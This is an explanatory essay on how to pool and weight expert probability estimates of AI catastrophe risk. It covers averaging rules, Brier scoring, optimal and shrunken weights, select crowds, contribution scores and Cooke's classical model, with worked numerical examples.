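# Whom to Weight When Combining Expert Judgments on AI Risk

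## How pooled estimates work and why weights matter

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people who know a subject. Analysts use it when there are too few past cases to estimate a risk by counting. There are no past cases of artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction, so the published figures for that risk rest on one person's judgment or an average of many people's judgments. The question an elicitation is meant to answer, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100, is called its target question. Aggregation, or pooling, combines the experts' answers into one.

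That step matters a great deal for AI because experts' answers differ so widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so two fair summaries of the same data differ by a factor of three. Estimates from AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) also differ, by roughly a factor of ten. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs a number to work with. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of the methods, list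 advice to policymakers among the reasons to pool, and they warn that no single strategy works for every occasion.

### Scoring a forecaster

Weighting some experts more than others requires a measure of how well each one forecasts. One such measure is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10% occur. Calibration is an incomplete measure, because a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to the long-run average, can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

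The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For rare events, even large relative errors barely change a forecaster's Brier score. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who states p scores worse than a perfect forecaster by (p − q)² on average. Stating 0.1% when the true probability is 1% therefore adds only 0.000081 per question. Random variation in the scores is far larger, so it would take about 2,000 independent questions of this kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Yet 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, the sort of gap that divides panels on AI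 risk.

### One panel, several answers

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 8.8%, and two thirds of that comes from the person who said 30%. The median, the middle answer, is 3%.

A third pool uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The analyst multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. For the panel, the pooled probability is 2.6%.

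The weighted linear pool multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. Weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from the lowest estimate to the highest, give 4.9%. The same weights in reverse order give 12.7%.

| Pool | The five people | Lowest estimate drops to 0.01% | Two more people join at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.8% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
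| Median | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% |

The last column affects every pooled estimate, although it involves no formal weighting. Whoever draws up the invitation list gives zero weight to everyone left off it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Some of that gap may come from the altered wording, the answer bands and the two years between the surveys, but the audience had also chosen to attend.

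The median is also a weighting scheme. It gives all the weight to the middle answer, and how far the other answers are from it makes no difference. So a panel that reports the median has chosen to treat an answer of 30% the same as one of 90%, as long as both are above the median.

The geometric mean of odds has the opposite problem. A single answer of exactly 0% makes it zero, even if everyone else on the panel answers 99%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of pooled forecasts from language models, follows a common convention in which any 0% answer makes the pooled estimate 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the estimate is 50%. The AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so this convention would put their joint estimate at 50%. In practice an analyst would replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

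The right pooling rule depends on why the panel disagrees. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out the conditions in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The arithmetic mean is correct if each panellist has a different model of the situation and exactly one of the models applies. If the panellists start from a common prior and each brings independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the prior counts only once. If they all repeat the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds is exact. A panel on AI risk is presumably some mixture of these cases, which is one reason the dispute over pooling rules continues. For two experts who say 1% and 10%, the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* favours the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, about 3.2%.

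*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that when experts' individual ranges of uncertainty are about right, a linear pool of their forecasts is underconfident. One remedy, called extremizing, multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But extremizing is dangerous for small probabilities. A factor of 2 would turn the invented panel's 2.6% into 0.07%, which is lower than any panelist's estimate.

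### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Averaging helps most when people err in different directions. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, called this bracketing, meaning that one estimate lies above the truth and the other below. Suppose an AI milestone arrives in 2040, and two forecasters had predicted 2035 and 2050. They missed by 5 and 10 years, or 7.5 on average, but the midpoint of their predictions missed by only 2.5. Had they predicted 2045 and 2050, the midpoint would have missed by 7.5 years, the same as their average miss. In their experiments, Larrick and Soll found that people often overlook bracketing and assume that an average of two judges' estimates can only be as good as the average judge.

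Soll asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle; the answer is $69. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that one random student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. Going from ten people to fifty improves accuracy no more than going from one to two.

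When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the outcome is either 0 or 1, so two estimates can never fall on opposite sides of it. The mean still does better than the average panellist, because the Brier score squares the errors. If no catastrophe happens, the five invented panellists score 0.0202 on average and their mean scores 0.0078. The difference of 0.0124 is the variance of their five estimates, and it is the same if the catastrophe does happen. But the mean is only guaranteed to beat the average panellist, and if no catastrophe happens, three of the five score better than the mean.

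Averaging does not reduce the error that judges share. If the errors of n judges each have a variance of 1 and correlate with one another at r, the variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/n. When r = 0.6, the variance is 0.68 with five judges and about 0.60 with a thousand, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.60. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a set of identical experts is equivalent to a single expert.

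Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 separate opinions would be. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Human panels whose members have read the same essays and know the same colleagues probably have a milder version of this problem.

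*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgments correlate as negatively as possible, so adding a less skilled judge who thinks differently can help more than adding a more skilled one who thinks like the rest. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) proved that when an analyst knows nothing about how two experts' information overlaps, no pooling rule has a better worst case than ignoring both and answering 50%. If the experts' signals are independent given the underlying state of the world, a simple rule based on log-odds comes within 0.026 of the ideal squared error. Real panels lie somewhere between these two cases.

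### The best weights for two judges

Skill and shared error come together in a formula that goes back to the economists Bates and Granger in 1969, and that Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give in its general form. Two judges estimate a quantity. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. The errors have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlate at r. The first judge gets weight w1 and the second gets the rest. The pool's error then has the variance

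w1²·s1² + (1 − w1)²·s2² + 2·w1·(1 − w1)·r·s1·s2

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

Let the first judge be the better one, with s1 = 1 and s2 = 1.5. If their errors are independent (r = 0), the formula gives the better judge a weight of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. The pool's error variance is also 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an equal average and 1 for the better judge alone. Equal weighting is not optimal here, but it is clearly better than relying on one judge.

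With r = 0.6, the formula gives 1.35/1.45, so the better judge's weight rises to 0.93. The equal average now has a variance of 1.26, which is worse than the better judge's variance of 1. Even the best possible pool has a variance of 0.99, because the second judge mostly repeats the first one's errors and adds some more. The equal average is worse than the better judge alone whenever r is above 0.25, which is not a high correlation for two people in the same field. Above r = 0.67, the second judge's weight becomes negative.

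By the same logic, equal weights can also be optimal for larger panels, for example if all forecasters are equally skilled and every pair's errors are equally correlated. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, more generally, equal weights are optimal exactly when the sum of a forecaster's error variance and their error covariances with all the others is the same for everyone. A mediocre forecaster with unusual errors can therefore deserve as much weight as a good one whose errors are similar to the rest of the panel's.

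All of this assumes unbiased judges. If a whole panel leans too high or too low on AI risk, no set of positive weights that sum to 1 can correct for it.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

The formula also requires values for s1, s2 and r, which in practice an analyst has to estimate, for instance by scoring people on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Economists have compared weights based on such estimates with plain averages for decades, and the plain average has repeatedly done surprisingly well. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and Wang and colleagues describe many instances. In one forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. In a study of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few schemes beat the simple average.

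Most explanations rely on estimation error, which the two judges can illustrate. A wrong weight adds to the error variance in proportion to the square of the mistake. With s2 = 1.5 and independent errors, the best weight is 0.69, and any estimate between 0.50 and 0.88 does better than equal weights. If the judges are closer in skill, with s2 = 1.1, the best weight is 0.55, and only estimates between 0.50 and about 0.60 do better. Even the exact optimum would reduce the variance by less than 1%. So when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them can improve the forecast only slightly, and a noisy estimate will often do worse than equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that the estimated optimum often lies further from the true one than equal weights do.

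Larger panels make this worse because there is more to estimate. Five people have five error variances and ten correlations, and thirty people have 465 such numbers in all. One alternative is to ignore the correlations and weight people by accuracy alone, which Wang and colleagues say has worked better in practice than estimating them. But this loses accuracy when errors are shared. In the example with r = 0.6, weights from accuracy alone give a variance of 1.08, which is lower than the equal average's but higher than the better judge's.

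The puzzle does not prove that weighting is useless. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the standard tests cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because noise in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences between the combinations. With enough data, modelling the panel can improve the pooled estimate. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) had 85 people's probabilities for 180 questions. Their model allowed for differences in skill and for correlated estimates, and it had better Brier scores than models that assumed independence, which were overconfident. No panel has a comparable forecasting record on AI catastrophes.

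The usual compromise is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated weights part of the way back towards equality. In the form that Feng and colleagues use, each of N forecasters gets the weight

λ/N + (1 − λ) × (estimated weight)

where λ = 1 means full equality and λ = 0 means full trust in the estimates. Take the two independent judges again, with s2 = 1.5, and set λ to one half. If the estimate is exactly right, shrinkage still keeps three quarters of the possible gain over equal weights. If the analyst overrates the better judge and arrives at 0.95, using that weight gives a variance of 0.91, worse than the equal average's 0.81, while the shrunken weight of 0.725 gives 0.70. Shrinkage cannot rescue an analyst who has mistaken the worse judge for the better one, though it does limit the damage.

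How far to shrink the weights depends on how reliable the data are. When Feng and colleagues used past performance to choose λ for forecasts of US stock returns, it was close to 1 at a horizon of one month, where noise obscured most of the signal, and fell at longer horizons. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick, 2024) keeps individual estimates of skill but replaces the separate correlations with a single common one. This method did better than the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with short records. Diebold and Shin (2019) proposed setting some forecasters' weights to zero, then shrinking the remaining weights towards equality. With full shrinkage, the result is a simple average of the remaining forecasters.

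## Averaging only the best judges

An analyst can use evidence of skill without estimating a separate weight for every judge. The simplest way is to take an equal-weighted average of a few good judges, a group psychologists call a select crowd. The analyst ranks the panel by some cue to ability, usually accuracy on past questions, then gives each of the top k judges a weight of 1/k and everyone else zero. Following a single expert (k = 1) and averaging the whole panel (k equal to the panel's size) are the two extremes of this method.

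Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested the method in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 archival data sets. They concluded that the average of five knowledgeable judges is accurate across a wide range of settings. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, note that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 did best in that study, hence its rule of thumb, "take the top five". Some of the data came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of economists. In an account published by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll explains that the researchers ranked the economists on their previous five quarters. As a group, the ten best forecast more accurately than the whole panel, and accuracy fell as more economists joined them.

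An earlier working paper by the same three researchers, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, compares the strategies on a smaller collection of data. The data include 40 laboratory data sets, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators. The researchers ranked judges only on earlier questions, using either the latest one or all of them. They then divided each strategy's error by the error of the average judge, so a lower ratio is better.

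| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole crowd | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge on the latest question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowd, ranked on the latest question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, ranked on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The figures for select crowds are averages over crowds of two to ten people. These crowds clearly beat the supposed best judge in all four comparisons, but their advantage over the whole crowd is much less secure. Only one of the four differences from the whole crowd is statistically clear, the one for economists ranked on the latest question. In the laboratory data, select crowds ranked the same way did slightly worse than the whole crowd. Some crowd sizes did better than these averages suggest. When people were ranked on their whole record, the average of the top seven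 beat the whole crowd in the laboratory data, as did the average of the top six in the economic data.

Relying on the judge with the best past record works badly because that judge was often just lucky. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveyed for the second half of 2005. For the next half-year, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. A select crowd is easier to choose well, since the analyst only has to find some of the better judges.

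A select group of judges can still be too small. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to choose which of 11 economists to rely on for 24 successive forecasts of a US interest rate. Always averaging all 11 would have given an average error of 0.48 percentage points. The top two from the previous round would have had an average error of 0.51, the top three 0.47, and a crowd of six 0.46. Students who were free to pick any subset most often picked two, and only 16 of the 80 students did better than the full average.

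### When five judges beat twenty

Whether a select crowd beats the full crowd depends on how much the judges differ in skill, how often their errors bracket the truth, and how well the cue tracks skill. A hypothetical panel of 20 unbiased judges shows how these conditions interact. The five good judges have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other fifteen have errors with a standard deviation of 2. In one version, every pair's errors correlate at 0.5, so two judges bracket the truth a third of the time if the errors are normally distributed. In the other, the errors are independent and two judges bracket the truth half the time. The table gives the error variance of each average.

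| Group | Errors correlate at 0.5 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| Five, all of them good | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Five, three of them good | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| Five, two of them good | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Five, one of them good | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| One good judge alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When errors are correlated, averaging all the judges gives a variance of 1.61. Averaging only five judges, chosen using a cue that identifies all five good ones, reduces the variance to 0.60, but a weak cue that identifies only one good judge raises it to 1.96. Choosing five judges at random gives 1.87 on average. To match the average of everyone, about two of the five chosen judges must be good, which is not a demanding standard.

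If errors are independent, averaging all twenty judges is more accurate than averaging the best five, even if the cue identifies those five perfectly. The other fifteen are twice as far off, but there are enough of them that averaging out their errors makes up for it. The benefit of selection also depends on differences in skill. If all twenty judges were as good as the best five and their errors correlated at 0.5, the full average would have a variance of 0.53 and the average of any five would have a variance of 0.60, so selection would do slight harm.

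A short track record is weak evidence of a judge's skill. If errors are independent and normally distributed, ranking judges on one past question puts a worse judge ahead of a good one 30% of the time. With four past questions, this falls to 10%.

The example also assumes that the good judges are no more alike than anyone else. On a panel about AI risk, a cue could easily select people who share training or an outlook. If the five good judges' errors correlated at 0.9, their average would have a variance of 0.92 instead of 0.60, hardly better than one of them alone.

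### Scoring judges by what they add

Ranking judges by their own accuracy ignores this overlap. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed a measure that takes some account of it, by asking how much worse the crowd does without a given judge. For a yes-or-no question, they score the crowd's average probability m as

score = 100 − 100 × (m − outcome)²

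which is the Brier score on a scale where higher is better. A perfect forecast scores 100 and an answer of 50% scores 75. They then remove one judge, recompute the average and score it again. The judge's contribution is the score with the judge minus the score without, averaged over all the questions that the judge answered. Judges whose contribution is zero or negative get no weight. The others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

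Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%, and it happens. The average is 60%, which scores 84. Without the first person, the average drops to 55% and the score to 79.75, so that person contributed 4.25 points. Removing one of the people who said 50% raises the score to 85.9, so that person contributed −1.9 points. The two who said 60% contributed nothing, because removing either leaves the average unchanged. If all five had said 90%, each would have scored an excellent 99 but contributed nothing, because the measure rewards people for improving on the average of the others.

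Budescu and Chen first tested contribution weights on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They used the 420 people who had answered at least 10 of 104 questions, and calculated the weights for each question from all the others. The plain average of the 420 scored 83.7. Contribution weights, which left 220 people in the crowd, scored 88.3. An equal average of those same 220 scored 86.5, so about 60% of the improvement came from dropping people and 40% from weighting the rest. Weights based on the judges' own past scores did worse than the plain average, at 77.4, probably because the volunteers chose which questions to answer, and someone who picked easy ones would have a good score without being a good forecaster. A contribution instead compares each judge with other people on the same question.

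Weights for a question could draw on the results of questions that closed later, which no real forecaster would have. Budescu and Chen therefore added 90 new questions and updated the weights only as each one closed. Contribution weights beat the plain average on 71 of the 90, with a mean score of 87.9 against 83.6, but did worse on the 16 questions about the economy.

The second test used professional forecasters from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, who spread their probability over ranges of inflation and economic growth. Someone who spread it evenly over the seven ranges in Budescu and Chen's analysis would have scored 57.2. For inflation, the plain average scored only 57.9, while contribution weights scored 61.0. An equal average of the six top contributors scored highest, at 62.6, but select crowds of fewer than three people did worse than the plain average. For economic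 growth, the plain average and the contribution weights both scored below the even spread, because the forecasters had very little knowledge for selection to draw on.

Budescu and Chen chose six as the best group size after seeing the results, so 62.6 somewhat overstates how well a group of six performs. Olsson and Loveday ran a stricter comparison on the American and European surveys of economists. They chose each crowd using data from one period and tested it on the next, across 30 combinations of region, indicator, period and horizon. An equal average of top contributors had 78% of the whole crowd's squared error. Weighting top contributors by contribution instead raised the error to 122%, with wide swings from case to case, because the weights were noisy. The most successful method started with everyone and repeatedly dropped the person whose removal most improved the average. It kept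 about ten people on average and had 74% of the whole crowd's error.

### Choosing the group in advance

The economists' surveys have at most a few dozen forecasters each. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, used a far larger crowd, the managers in an online fantasy football game based on the English Premier League. Each manager picks a team of real footballers and every week names one captain, whose points count double. They treated each choice of captain as a vote and calculated how many points the most popular captain earned over the 2012/13 season.

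They made the ranking before looking at that season. A simple statistical model predicted each manager's score from the number of seasons played and their average rank in those seasons. They fitted it on earlier seasons, leaving out the 61,635 managers they later used for the test. The model was fairly crude and explained about a fifth of the variation in scores.

Copying a random manager's captain choices would have earned 212 points on average, and following the vote of all 61,635 managers would have earned about 280. Every group of top-ranked managers, from the single best to the best 10,000, earned more than 300. Yet 93% of those 10,000 managers scored below 300 with their own captains, so voting still added a great deal after selection. Weighting the votes by predicted skill helped only slightly more. The test covers a single season of one game, but the researchers chose the groups in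 advance, which makes it stronger evidence than searching for good subgroups after the results are in.

Goldstein and colleagues also give a model of why adding informed people can make a group less accurate. Managers vote between two footballers. The best manager is right 80% of the time, and accuracy falls slightly with each step down the ranking, but never below 50%. A majority vote is most accurate with the top 61 managers. After that, each new voter adds more noise than information, and a large enough crowd does worse than the best manager alone.

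A recent comparison shows the same pattern among AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, compete with one another and with professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against a team of ten professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

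How Metaculus chose the ten bots affects how much this result proves. In the spring 2026 tournament, it formed the team from the bots that finished in the top ten of that season's leaderboard. If it did the same in the summer, it picked the ten after seeing the season's results, and part of the gap of nearly 12 points reflects luck in the ranking. A test like the one in fantasy football would choose the ten by their spring results and score them in the summer.

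### The missing ranking

All of these select crowds depend on ranking judges by their past answers to similar questions. New results came in every quarter for the economists and every week for the fantasy managers. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and one that caused human extinction would leave nobody to rank the judges.

Asking the panel every year whether a catastrophe will happen within twelve months would not fill the gap. As long as none happens, the people with the lowest estimates get the best scores, whether or not their estimates are reasonable. Contribution weights also favor low estimates, because removing anyone below the panel's average raises that average and worsens its score. In the earlier panel of five, the three with the best scores after a year without a catastrophe would be those who said 0.1%, 1% and 3%. Keeping only them would lower the mean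 from 8.8% to 1.4%, though one such year is very weak evidence about who is right.

The alternative is to rank people on other questions, such as near-term AI progress or world events, and hope that the skill carries over. This has some support from the volunteers' website, where contributions in politics, policy, military affairs, business and the economy all correlated positively with one another. The European survey is less encouraging. Only 27% of the forecasters made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, and 41% did so on only one. If the two had been unrelated, about 50% would have done so on only one. Forecasts of growth were so poor that a ranking on them may be mostly noise, so the true overlap could be larger. But these were the same professionals forecasting two figures for the same economy nine months ahead, and next year's AI benchmarks differ much more from human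 extinction by 2100. Choosing people by credentials or other cues that need no past answers avoids the wait for results, but an analyst would still need some reason to think that at least two in five of those chosen are good judges.

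## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions: the classical model

An analyst can give a panel a short track record in a single day by asking its members seed questions along with the target questions. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the targets. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out in a 1991 book. It takes its name from classical hypothesis testing, the source of its main score. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

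Every expert answers each question with three numbers, their 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For example, an expert asked how many days an eruption will last might answer 10, 40 and 200, which makes 10 to 200 days their 90% range.

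These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well the true answers to the seeds fit those probabilities. Let p stand for the list (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and s for the shares of true answers that actually fell in each bin. The mismatch between them is

I(s; p) = Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k)

added up over the four bins, with an empty bin counting as zero. It is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If an expert is calibrated and the N seeds are independent of one another, the quantity 2N·I(s; p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The calibration score is the p-value from that curve, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. A score near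 1 gives no reason to doubt the expert, and a score near 0 is hard to put down to luck.

Calibration alone would let an expert do well with ranges too wide to be of use, so the model adds an information score. This compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over the whole span of the panel's answers, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of that span that bin k takes up, the score for one question is

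Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score. But the score does not depend on width alone. In Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because that answer packs 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

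Experts whose calibration score reaches a cut-off get a weight proportional to calibration times information, and the rest get zero. To find the best cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn, starting with the lowest, so the worst-calibrated experts are dropped first. Each cut-off produces a different pool with its own quantiles for the seed questions, so the analyst can score each pool as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the pool with the highest product of calibration and information.

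The classical model combines the experts' whole distributions in a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can give very misleading results. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A linear pool would keep most of the probability in the two original ranges.

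### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. About one of the ten true answers should lie outside an expert's 90% ranges. For expert A, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers, so two lie outside the ranges. For expert B, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six lie outside.

A's mismatch is 2 × 0.1·ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4·ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time. So A's calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds, because a perfect match would require a fractional number of answers in each bin. B's mismatch is 0.751, which gives 15.0 and a calibration score of 0.0018.

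Now let B be twice as informative as A, with information scores of 2 and 1. Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.0036 for B and 0.83 for A, so B gets 0.4% of the weight, or none if the calibration cut-off is above 0.0018. To get the same weight as A, B would have to be about 460 times as informative. Among 322 experts in earlier studies, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, so the highest was only about 15 times the lowest. In practice, information therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration.

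| True answers in the four bins | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 5, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.0018 |

The score falls steeply once an expert misses more than twice. An expert who never misses because their ranges are so wide still gets 0.55. One unlucky question can therefore cut an expert's weight by more than half.

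Scores near the top of the scale can also be odd. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gives the same ranges as A but whose medians exactly match the true answer on four questions. The scoring rule puts an exact match in the bin below the median, so the counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1 and the score drops to 0.39, compared with A's 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against treating this as a real difference in quality, but the weighting still reflects it, and A would get twice as much weight as the more accurate expert.

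With only ten seeds, luck also matters. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulates a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seeds, this expert has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting someone as miscalibrated, and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. With five seeds, the chance of outscoring that colleague is 24%. Cooke's rule of thumb is that it takes about 20 seeds to tell such an expert from a good one. Real experts are often this overconfident or worse. Of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data, about three quarters scored below 0.05.

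### Performance on questions that did not set the weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 professional studies done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and used 7 to 17 test questions. Colson and Cooke compared pools by combined score, which is calibration times information. Performance-weighted pools beat equally weighted pools in 32 of the 33 studies, and their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high (the geometric mean of the ratios).

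That comparison is in-sample, meaning that the same seeds were used to set the weights and to score the result. This favours performance weights, since the analyst picks the cut-off that maximises that score. A true test would use the target questions, but their answers are seldom known in time to be useful. Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights on 80% of a study's seeds (the training set) and scoring both pools on the remaining 20% (the test set). With ten seeds there are 45 ways to choose the eight for training, and they averaged the scores over all of them.

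Performance weights now did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be 0.001. But the typical ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and the ratios for single studies ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5. Out of sample, the performance-weighted pools did better because they were twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, although their calibration score was about 75% as high.

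An analyst worried about extreme outcomes may not want to trade calibration for narrower ranges. The test also makes that trade look better than it is, because two test seeds can barely detect overconfidence. On two seeds, a pool whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the answers has an average calibration score of about 0.33, against 0.56 for a perfectly calibrated pool, so it scores higher overall if it is twice as informative. On ten test seeds, the averages in Cooke's simulations are 0.13 and 0.44, and the overconfident pool scores lower overall even if it is twice as informative.

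Performance weights have also done well on tests that depend less on narrowness, though by smaller margins. When Colson and Cooke used half the seeds for training and half for testing, performance weights did better than equal weights in 22 of 33 studies, with a typical ratio of 1.28. They also cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that covered every possible split in 62 mostly older studies. The median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weighted pool in 74% of 75 million predictions, a comparison that doesn't depend on width. Those predictions overlap, however, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

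By 2020 the database had grown to 49 studies with 580 seeds, and Cooke and colleagues repeated the 80% test. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They were again more informative but slightly less well calibrated, with an average out-of-sample calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The gain depended mostly on whether the panel contained at least one good expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score under performance weights was typically 2.1 times that under equal weights, compared with 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts and seeds mattered less.

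Cooke and colleagues also looked at point forecasts. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such estimates, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times that of the equal-weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling their distributions instead of averaging their medians. Performance weighting reduced the error by a further factor of about 1.13, which probably overstates the benefit because the weights were set using the same seed questions.

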